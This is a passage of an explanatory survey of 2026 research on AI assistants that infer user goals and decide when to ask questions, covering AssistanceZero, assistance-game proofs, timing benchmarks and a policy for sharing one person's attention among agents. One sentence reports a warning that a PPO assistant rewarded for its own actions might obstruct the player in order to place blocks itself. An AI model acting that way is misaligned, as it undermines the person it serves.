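AssistanceZero is based on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining tree search with a neural network. AlphaZero's network suggests good moves and estimates how well a position will turn out. Laidlaw and colleagues added two outputs, one that predicts the player's next action and one that predicts which type of block belongs at each location. The network represents its belief about the house as about 11,000 probabilities (ten block types at each of 1,100 locations) instead of a list of 10^400 possible houses.

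The search uses the four outputs in each simulation:

1. It picks an action for the assistant, guided by the network's suggestions and the results of earlier simulations.
2. It draws the player's action from the predicted probabilities.
3. It estimates the reward from the predicted blocks. If there is an 80% chance that oak belongs at a location, placing oak there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
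4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, and uses the network's estimate for the rest of the game.

During training, the assistant plays with a simulated player. The training program has access to the plan of each house, so it can correct the network's predictions. It also adjusts the suggested actions to match the ones the search favored.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy directly from its rewards, without search. The table gives the results with a simulated player who learned by imitating people, on 1,000 games with houses that weren't in the training data:

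| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Assistant's share of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, search switched off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

PPO probably failed because it had to learn to predict the house and act on the prediction at the same time, from a noisy reward that also depended on the player's actions. Early in training, most blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best version of PPO earned rewards only for its own actions, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

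The quality of the simulated player, or user model, also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people and used them to test eight user models. Models that only maximised the reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly, and the assistants trained with them did worst. Purely imitative models predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with piKL, a combination of the two approaches that searches for good actions but stays close to what people usually do.

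Laidlaw and colleagues also used a piKL player to compare AssistanceZero with smaller versions of two common ways to train assistants. One assistant predicted the player's next actions and carried out those it was confident about, like software that autocompletes code. The other started from this model and then learned to imitate a human expert who was helping players. Both reduced the player's actions by only four or five, from 245, while AssistanceZero reduced them to 179. The researchers didn't compare it with full RLHF, because people would find it hard to judge isolated actions such as moving left.

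In the test with real people, 16 participants each built the same house five times. The first build was solo practice. They then built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero's ability to learn from corrections impressed them.

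### Guarantees proved in 2026

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee that its policy is close to the best possible. Two papers from July 2026 prove such guarantees for simpler games.

In each round of the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the person takes one action, the assistant responds with one, and both see the reward. Even with rounds this short, a game with ten possible preferences and five actions for each player has about 30 billion policy pairs, because there are 5^10 ways for the person to act and 5^5 ways for the assistant to respond.

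Treating the assistant's policy as a menu avoids a search through all these pairs. The menu lists the assistant's response to each action the person might take, and the person picks the action and response that best suit their current preference. A new item helps less when the menu already has many good ones, and these diminishing returns make it possible to get close to the best result without checking every option.

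The resulting algorithms guarantee a total reward over T rounds of at least

(1 − 1/e) · (reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (a term that grows roughly as T^(3/4)).

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 63%. The last term grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average per round shrinks towards zero, but halving that average takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of the person's actions into policies for the assistant, the term grows only as √T, and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63% unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

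These guarantees require the person to follow a particular learning algorithm too, and to change policy only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant also has to see the reward after every round, which a real assistant often can't. Each round consists of one action by each player, so the guarantees don't cover a long task with a single hidden goal, such as baking a pie over two hours. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave that case to future work.

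*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac, covers longer tasks, but only games in which the person can reveal the goal in a single action. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1.

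Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 30%. The person puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes people act as if alone expects someone who wants the wide shape to do this always, and someone who wants the tall shape to do it half the time. Its probability for the wide shape rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. The robot also completes the tall shape if the person starts with a block on top. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below one third, the person cannot get that shape.

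The robot can avoid this mistake by assuming that the person anticipates it. Someone who wants the tall shape would then put a block on top, because the robot is sure to respond to that correctly, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if every goal has at least one action that signals it unambiguously and giving the signal never makes the result worse. In such games, QMDP's assumption that the goal will be known after one step is correct. The program can check these conditions and find the policies in time proportional to the product of the number of goals and the number of actions available to each of the two players. With 10 goals and 20 actions per player, that is about 4,000 combinations.

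The proof requires at least as many actions as goals, because each goal needs its own signal. This rules out the Minecraft game, which has 20,000 actions and 10^400 possible houses. The proof also assumes that both players know the robot's initial belief and that the person is perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only in calculations for the block-building example, without real people.

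### Would a model trained at scale reason this way?

Rohin Shah considers assistance games a great framework but has chosen not to work on them, mainly because they don't seem to solve the problem if general AI comes from scaling up deep learning. Training a large model amounts to searching for a program that performs well on the training examples. To get the safety benefits of assistance, that program would itself have to remain uncertain about what people want and learn from their behaviour. But developers only constrain what the program does on the training examples. Many programs could perform well on them, and only some would reason like an assistant in an assistance game. Shah would be more enthusiastic if general AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search.

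Suppose the Minecraft assistant removes a whole row of blocks after the player breaks one. It may have inferred that the wall is too tall, or it may have learned a habit of clearing the row whenever a player breaks one of its blocks. If players in training only broke blocks to lower walls, an assistant that made the inference and one that had the habit would behave identically in training, but they would differ when someone broke a block to make a window.

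AssistanceZero is a partial answer to this objection. Its designers built in goal prediction and a search that uses it, rather than relying on training to produce them. It also worked with houses and people that weren't part of its training. It did just as well with the search switched off, which shows that a network can learn to act like a good assistant without planning explicitly at each step. Memory was essential, as Shah's account of assistance would suggest. A version without it built nothing useful, presumably because it couldn't combine evidence from the player's earlier actions.

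But with the search switched off, the network chooses actions without consulting its own goal predictions. This raises Shah's question again, because good results don't reveal whether the network still reasons about the goal internally. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the experiment can't show what the assistant would do with a very different kind of goal. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in a similar way, with messages as actions and a second model playing the user. They expect this to encourage clarifying questions, but they didn't test it.

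## How the value of an answer changes as the work proceeds

In the pie example, the robot could work for an hour before asking Alice anything, because the plain crust suited every filling. In other tasks, an agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps) often has to choose a file format or data source near the start, and its later steps depend on that choice. If the user answers after that, the agent may have to discard some of its work or may have no time left to use the answer.

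### Commitment

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, analyse this problem in terms of **commitment**, the share of the work that an agent has already done on an unconfirmed assumption and would lose if the assumption proved wrong. If C(t) is the commitment at time t, they argue that

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

Suppose an agent has to make ten tables of quarterly sales, and the user hasn't specified whether to use calendar quarters or the company's fiscal quarters. The two are equally likely, each correct table is worth 1, and the agent has time to make each table only once. If it guesses, it can expect a total of 5. An answer at the start would guarantee 10, so it is worth 5.

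Suppose the agent guesses calendar quarters and has made four tables when the answer arrives. If the guess was right, the total is 10. If it was wrong, the total is 6, because the agent can still make the other six tables correctly. The average is 8, so the answer is now worth 3. The bound gives the same number, since commitment is 40% and 5 × (1 − 0.4) = 3. If the agent had spent that time downloading the sales records and removing duplicates, which both kinds of table require, commitment would be zero and the answer would still be worth 5.

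The bound assumes that the agent can't undo or repeat committed work. If it had time to redo the four wrong tables at a loss of 0.5 each, the late answer would be worth 4, which exceeds the bound. An answer can also lose value faster than the bound suggests if adapting the finished work causes new mistakes. In one of Gulati and colleagues' tasks, agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands. Some introduced rounding or formatting errors when they rescaled their finished work and scored lower than agents that never learned of the rule.

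The definition of C(t) is also a problem. Gulati and colleagues define it as the fraction of the actions so far that depend on the missing fact. Taken literally, that fraction would be 100% after the first table, so the bound would imply that an answer is worthless with nine tables still to go. The bound makes sense only if C(t) is a share of the whole task, as in the example above.

They expected commitment to grow at different rates for different kinds of missing fact. A missing "goal", in their narrow sense, is a fact about what to deliver, such as the file format. Nearly every later step depends on it, so the answer should lose value quickly. A missing "input" is the location of the data. It affects fewer steps, and the agent can often find the data by looking around, so the answer should lose value more slowly. A missing "constraint" is a rule the result must follow, such as a date range.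 An agent may break such a rule before noticing it. They expected answers about missing background knowledge, or "context", to lose value in the same way as answers about goals.

### Supplying the missing fact at different times

Gulati and colleagues tested these predictions on 84 task variants from LHAW, a benchmark made by removing details from complete instructions. The underlying tasks come from three older benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, in which agents use online tools and data services; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all the variants, while DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas.

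Each model attempted each variant three times under each of seven conditions, for 6,048 runs in total. In one condition, the model had full instructions, and in another it never received the missing fact. In the other five, it received the fact 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through the expected length of the task, based on how many actions the same model took with full instructions. The fact arrived as a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The models couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measured the value of an answer separately from the ability to notice that something was missing.

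The table gives the share of cases (one model on one task) in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded:

| Missing fact | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
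| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

One MCP-Atlas task shows the steep fall in the first row. The user wants data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", which means CSV, a plain table format. Without that detail, the models produced JSON, a data-exchange format. When they learned about CSV at 10%, they used it from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. At 90%, all three had already finished the task in the wrong format.

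Some of the other results are weak evidence about timing. On TheAgentCompany, even with full instructions, the models solved only 20% of the goal variants, 29% of the input variants and none of the constraint variants. On MCP-Atlas, they solved 12% of the constraint variants with or without the missing rule, so leaving it out caused no loss that an answer could make up. The results for missing context come from very few tasks.

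Gulati and colleagues also measured what share of the actions before the answer did not appear in the runs with full instructions. This share rose from zero at 10% to 22% at 90% on TheAgentCompany, and from 38% to 53% on MCP-Atlas. They treat these figures as upper limits on wasted work, because an agent that explores a database without knowing which table it needs may still learn something useful. The low figures for TheAgentCompany's office tasks make sense, since an agent has to open the browser and find the right page whatever the user wants.

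### Checking the conclusions

In their abstract, Gulati and colleagues draw three conclusions that their figures support only in part: an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the work, an answer about the input keeps some value until about the halfway point, and any answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer.

On MCP-Atlas, full instructions raise success on the goal variants from 0.40 to 0.80. An answer given 10% of the way through the work recovers 95% of that gap, one at 30% recovers a quarter, and one at 50% recovers a tenth. The value reaches zero at 70%. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer about the goal still recovers about two thirds of the gap at 90%.

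The contrast between goals and inputs is also weaker than the abstract suggests. On MCP-Atlas, an input answer recovers about half the gap at 10% but only an eighth at 30% and 50%, so by 30% it has lost at least as much of its value as a goal answer has.

Late answers can do harm, most clearly on MCP-Atlas, where the success rate is 0.25 when an answer about inputs arrives 90% of the way through the work, compared with 0.33 with no answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about goals, inputs and constraints are all better than no answer, and an answer about constraints at 90% still closes about half the gap.

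The samples are small. The MCP-Atlas results for missing goals come from 18 cases, so the drop from 0.78 to 0.50 means nine successes instead of 14. The apparent harm from late answers about inputs amounts to about two successes out of 28. The MCP-Atlas tasks are also short, at 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means the first or second action and "30%" is at most four actions later. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks were expected to take only one action, which makes all five timings identical and flattens the curves.

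After correcting for multiple comparisons, Gulati and colleagues found that answers had a significant benefit only when they concerned goals or constraints, in tasks where the missing fact causes failure. The latest answers with a significant benefit came 30% of the way through the work. Answers about inputs had no significant benefit at any point, though with so few cases the study could easily have missed a real one.

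They argue that the effect of timing depends mostly on the task, because different models' results were strongly correlated. But they compared success rates, and two models that do poorly on the same tasks will have correlated success rates even if timing affects them differently.

The scripted messages are another limitation. A real agent asks when it notices a gap, and the user answers that question. In the experiment, the missing fact arrived at a preset moment, sometimes in a message that made little sense, such as "I'm looking at last month of 2022. Also, 0.50." Gulati and colleagues regard their curves as upper bounds on the value of information, but an agent might make better use of a clear reply to its own question.

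Another experiment found much less decline. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 165 website tasks in which the user left out a necessary detail and supplied it later. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 13.9% of the tasks without the detail, 47.3% when it arrived a fifth of the way through, and 57.0% when it arrived four fifths of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate fell from 47.3% to 42.4% between the same two points, but remained far above the 13.3% it managed without the detail.

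The website tasks may involve less commitment. In one, an agent is comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user adds that the trip starts at Randyland. The agent can succeed by changing the starting point and recalculating the route, which takes only a few steps, but it fails if it leaves the old starting point in the form and reports the wrong times. The answer is still valuable at that stage, but only if the agent corrects everything that depended on its old assumption.

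### When models ask

To see when models would ask by themselves, Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany, 100 for each of three models, with a tool for questioning a simulated user. The results were:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average time of first question | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 23 |
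| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | | 0 |

The researchers had told the models that the task might be missing critical information and that they should use the tool to ask for it. Gemini 3 Flash still never asked.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time, since a question 43% or 50% of the way through comes long after the early period when answers about the goal are most valuable. But the evidence for that early period comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, where these sessions took place, answers about the goal made no clear difference at any time. Asking more often wasn't associated with better results either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, though the two models differ in many other ways.

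Newer models ask earlier, at least in one kind of work. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 31 tasks from paid consulting projects in operations research, the mathematics of planning problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. The agents could question a simulated client at any point. Depending on the model, they asked between 86.7% and 98.3% of their questions before writing any code to solve the problem. These figures aren't directly comparable with the percentages for GPT-5.2, because an agent may study the client's files for a long time before it starts to code.

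Models still vary widely in how often they ask questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on browser tasks for simulated users with different backgrounds. On tasks that involved taking an action, such as sending an email or booking a stay, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 53.5% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 49.3% and Grok 4.6 in 2.8%. On tasks that involved finding information, the rates were 23.0%, 11.8% and 1.3%.

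### Asking too early

An agent commits to more as the work proceeds, so it helps to ask questions early, which also gives the user time to reply while the agent does other things. But an agent that hasn't looked at anything yet doesn't know which questions are worth asking, which is a reason not to ask them all at the start.

Suppose the pie robot can ask Alice about the filling now, at a penalty of 1, or look in the kitchen first. If there is a 40% chance that the kitchen contains only apples and the shops are shut, looking first makes the question pointless 40% of the time and reduces the average penalty by 0.4. Looking doesn't commit the robot to anything, so if it still needs to ask, the answer is worth as much as before.

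Looking first can also reveal gaps that are hard to see in the request. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice missing, ambiguous or contradictory information while they work. For example, a request to filter a database by overall rating looks clear until the agent finds seven columns with similar labels, any of which could be the overall rating. Claude Opus 4.6's questions uncovered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the request. Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that gaps would emerge during the work, so the difference is probably smaller for requests that are obviously incomplete. In their tests, the difference was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself.

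Forcing an agent to ask before acting can make it perform worse. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li and colleagues reran their tasks with GPT-6 Astra and required at least one question before any action. The average score barely changed for requests in the simulated users' own words, from 0.434 to 0.421. For the 36 action tasks with complete instructions, it fell from 0.583 to 0.472, as five tasks went from success to failure and one from failure to success.

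The failures occurred because the simulated user answered with a requirement that wasn't in the instructions, and the agent followed it. In a similar failure without the rule, an agent asked which year the user meant, and four simulated users replied 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024. All four attempts failed, while the same model succeeded when it had the original instructions and didn't ask. If the agent had checked the website first, it could have seen that only one year was possible. Part of the harm comes from the simulation, since 78% of the users' answers added details that weren't in the task. But a real person who hasn't seen the website could also name a year that it doesn't cover.

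The best time to ask is often after the agent has examined the material and before it takes a step that depends on the answer. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with a more flexible one on 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs. In the first arrangement, the agent could inspect the files and question a simulated client without limit, but had to finish asking before it wrote any code. In the second, it could alternate between asking and coding. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49 projects when it asked first and 26 when it alternated. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 39 when it asked first and 13 when it alternated.

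This result is surprising, because an agent that may ask at any time could still choose to ask everything first. The agents that alternated also did worse when the researchers tested their understanding of the requirements. The researchers suggest that these agents confused old assumptions with new information as they revised their code. Both models are relatively small, and stronger ones may do better.

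Some questions can't be asked before coding starts, because only a draft reveals the problem. In the operations research tasks, Wang and colleagues checked which questions led to a confirmed fix for a specific problem. Of the questions asked before coding, 10.6% to 37.0% did, depending on the model. Among the few later questions, the share reached about 56% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash once it had a first draft, and 71% for Hy4 Preview when it had a complete solution that hadn't yet passed its own checks. These are the best results, and they come from small groups of questions. The measure also favours late questions, because a routine request for the client's rules at the start doesn't count as fixing anything.

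## Working while a question waits, and sharing one person's attention

A **blocking question** pauses an agent's task until the answer arrives, while a **non-blocking question** leaves the agent free to do any work that doesn't depend on the answer. The agent can also look for the answer itself, for example in old emails or order records. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study how an agent should divide its time between these options and what changes when several agents need answers from the same person.

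In the main example, a manager has delegated a purchase to an agent. The agent has to choose a supplier, but the manager hasn't specified the longest acceptable delivery time. Earlier orders may or may not contain that limit.

The model divides time into periods, each long enough for one search or one unit of work. In each period, the agent searches the records, does work that is needed whatever the answer (such as collecting prices), or waits. It can also send the manager one question per task. The question stays **pending** until the manager answers it or the agent **withdraws** it because a search has succeeded. The manager is available in each period with probability a, and the agent must decide whether to send the question before it knows if the manager is available.

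There are four costs:

- **Delay** costs w for every period in which the task is unfinished, and w is higher for urgent tasks.
- **Searching** costs c each time, for computing and the use of tools.
- **Notification** costs κ, for the interruption when a question arrives.
- **Answering** costs η, for the time the manager spends on a reply.

The user cost consists of notification and answering. The model separates them because a withdrawn question interrupts the manager but doesn't require a reply. The agents never build on an unconfirmed assumption, so their commitment stays at zero and a late answer loses value only through the delay.

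### Searching again or asking

Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

The numerator is the chance that k searches fail and the next one succeeds. The denominator is the chance that k searches fail, either because the answer isn't there or because the agent keeps missing it.

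Suppose p is 0.6 and α is 0.5. The first search succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If it fails, the records are less likely to contain the answer, and the chance of success falls to 0.15 / 0.70 = 0.21. After a second failure, it falls to 0.075 / 0.55 = 0.14.

Now suppose the agent has finished all its other work and has already sent the question. The manager is available half the time, so the expected wait is two periods. If delay costs 1 per period and answering costs 1, a successful search saves 3. The agent should search whenever the manager is away and

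q(k) · (η + w/a) > c.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the records contain the answer | Chance that the next search finds it | Expected saving from searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 43% | 21% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 27% | 14% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 16% | 8% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 9% | 4% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 4% | 2% | 0.07 |

If a search costs 0.1, the agent should give up after five failures.

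A separate threshold determines when to send the question. The agent should ask as soon as asking costs no more than searching once more and asking only if that search fails. This threshold depends on the cost of notification, which the agent can avoid until it asks. With the numbers above, the agent should ask immediately if notification costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8. If notification costs 60, the agent should search six times before asking, although an agent with a question already pending would stop searching after five.

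Wang and colleagues prove that two such thresholds are enough for an agent with no other work left. The agent only has to count its failed searches and remember whether it has asked.

### Why other work can be a reason to ask sooner

An agent with plenty of other work might seem to have less reason to interrupt anyone. But the person can answer while the agent works, so asking early can save time. Suppose the agent needs an hour to collect prices and another to calculate total costs, and the manager always replies during the second hour after a question arrives:

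| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and stop (blocking) | Wait | Manager answers | Collect prices | Calculate costs |
| Work first, then ask | Collect prices | Calculate costs | Wait | Manager answers |
| Ask and keep working (non-blocking) | Collect prices | Calculate costs while manager answers | | |

A non-blocking question, which lets the agent keep working while it waits for the manager's answer, halves the time. Asking after the work is finished is as slow as asking at the start and stopping to wait, because in both cases the agent and the manager take turns working.

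The comparison is closer when the agent could find the answer itself. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the delivery time, and one search settles whether they do. The manager is available half the time, a search costs 0.1, and the other three costs are 1 each. The expected total costs are:

| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the manager is away |
|---|---|---|
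| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first, since a successful search finishes the task. An agent with other work left should ask first, because searching would use up a period it needs for that work. If the manager is free, the answer arrives while the agent works, and the task is finished in one period. The chance that the manager has to answer therefore rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has other work.

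Asking first is better by only 0.05 here, and that advantage disappears if the burden of a notification is more than 1.1 instead of 1. A designer who slightly underestimates this burden would make the wrong decision, though the loss would also be small.

Whether the agent should ask first also depends on whether it can withdraw the question. In some systems, the agent stops looking for the answer once it asks. In this example, asking first would then cost 4.00 and searching first would cost 3.60, so the agent should search first. If it can keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question, asking first costs 3.55. Compared with searching first, this saves 0.75 in delay and 0.05 in searches but adds 0.75 in notifications and answers. The option to withdraw questions can therefore lead to more questions and answers, even though it lowers the total cost.

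Wang and colleagues also checked cases where the agent can search repeatedly. In at least 88% of the settings, an extra unit of work made the best policy require more answers from the person. Withdrawal lowered the total cost in every setting and increased the number of answers in 19% to 40% of them. They conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses a person's attention.

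### Several agents and one person

In an example from Wang and colleagues, one coding agent is preparing daily sales figures and needs to know which time zone to use. Another is building a checkout page and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If both questions go to the same developer, answering one delays the answer to the other.

Most people who use agents rarely face this problem yet. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed a week's use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating coding and other work, in June 2026. They counted how many agents each person had running at once, ignoring overlaps of less than 30 seconds. About 64% of individual customers and 67% of users in outside organisations never had two running together. Only 10.7% of OpenAI staff never did, and nearly 29% had five or more running at some point. The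 median OpenAI employee ran agents for a total of 2.5 hours a day, while an employee at the 99th percentile ran them for about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running nonstop. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI isn't a typical workplace, because its staff know the models well and have no usage limits.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. It identifies human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and staff now build tools to monitor agents. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, says interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one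 asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead describes the 80% as a share of delays. Some of this waiting may not involve questions, since a session can also be idle until the employee gives it the next task.

In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent's idle time matters only because it delays a task, and the effect depends on how long the delay is and how urgent the task is.

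### Why agents can't rank their own questions

A simple way to share a person's attention is to score each question on its own task, for example by the task's urgency, and have the person answer the highest-scoring question first. Such scores work well in many scheduling problems, but Wang and colleagues prove that none is always right when agents can also search for answers.

Their counterexample has three tasks, which we can think of as purchases of a pump, a printer and a desk:

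| Purchase | Cost of delay per period | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | 4 | 75% |
| Printer | 1 | 10% |
| Desk | 0.5 | 0% |

The agents have no other work left. The manager is always available but can answer only one question per period. One search settles whether the records contain the answer and costs 0.01, while notification and answering cost 0.05 each. With the best choices afterwards, the expected total costs are:

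| First answer is about | Pump and printer only | All three purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | 6.100 | 7.650 |
| Printer | 6.135 | 7.360 |
| Desk | | 7.860 |

With only the pump and the printer, the manager should answer about the pump first while the printer's agent searches. The first period costs 5.11: 5 for delay, 0.10 for the question and answer, and 0.01 for the search. The printer's search fails 90% of the time, and a second period for the printer then costs 1.10, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 6.10. If the manager answers about the printer first, the pump's search fails only 25% of the time, but a second period for the pump costs 4.10, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.10 = 6.135.

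Adding the desk reverses the order. The first period now costs 5.61 whether the manager starts with the pump or the printer. Starting with the pump leaves a 90% chance that the printer and the desk both still need answers, at a further cost of 2.20, and a 10% chance that only the desk does, at 0.60. The total is 5.61 + 0.90 × 2.20 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 7.65. Starting with the printer leaves a 75% chance that the pump's agent finds its own answer and only the desk remains, at 0.60, and a 25% chance that the pump and the desk both remain, at 5.20. The total is 5.61 + 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 5.20 = 7.36.

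The pump and the printer are the same in both situations, so a score calculated from each task alone can't rank the pump above the printer in one and below it in the other, as it would need to.

### Putting a price on shared attention

The best order therefore depends on all the open tasks, but the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues propose an approximation called the Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP), which considers tasks individually and in pairs.

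PCP first calculates V_i, the lowest expected cost of task i if it had a person to itself. It then calculates V_ij, the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j if they share one person. The difference,

Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j,

is the price of sharing. Suppose the manager is available half the time and two agents have nothing left to do but wait for answers that only the manager can give. If delay costs 4 per period for one task and 1 for the other, the manager should answer the more urgent question first. The less urgent task then waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2.

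To estimate the cost of a set of tasks, PCP adds up the single costs and the pairwise prices. For 48 tasks, this requires solving 48 single problems and 1,128 pairs in advance. In each period, PCP compares plans that each specify which question to send, which question to answer if the person is available, and what every agent should do. It chooses the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost, observes what happens, and repeats.

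PCP is optimal when at most two tasks still need answers. It also gets the three purchases right, because any answer leaves at most two of them open, and the estimate is then exact. If no search can still succeed, PCP's expected cost is at most twice the lowest possible. There is no such general guarantee while searches are still useful. Wang and colleagues give a way to check individual cases, but it takes about as much computing as finding the best policy.

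Looking only at pairs of tasks can miss a bottleneck that involves more of them. Suppose twelve agents each have nine periods of work left, and each needs one answer from a person who is always available. Any two agents can get their answers before their work runs out, so all the prices are zero at first, but the person can't answer twelve questions in nine periods. A version of PCP that postpones questions when the estimates are tied waits too long and costs 163, compared with the optimal 114. PCP avoids this by answering a question when they are tied.

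### How well it worked

Wang and colleagues tested PCP on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, small enough that they could calculate the optimal cost. They compared it with three simple rules and with a version of PCP without the prices, in which each agent plans as if it were the only one asking the person. "Always ask" submits questions one at a time, most urgent first, and never searches. "Ask in random order" ignores urgency. "Search once, then ask" finishes the other work, searches once, and asks the person if the search fails.

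| Policy | Average cost above optimal | Largest cost above optimal | Average saving with PCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% | |
| PCP without prices | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Ask in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

PCP's savings of 18% to 31% over the simple rules come mostly from each agent deciding better when to search, work or ask. The prices add only about 1% on average in these small sets, but they matter more when more agents share the person. In larger simulations, their saving rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48, where PCP also required about five fewer answers from the person.

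In a further test, language-model agents did the work. Each of four agents had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver in time, without knowing the deadline. The model, GPT-6.1 Sol, extracted prices, calculated costs and read the documents that each search returned, which included outdated and irrelevant ones. A script played the manager. The average costs over ten sets of tasks per setting were:

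| Manager available | Cost of a search | PCP | PCP without prices | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

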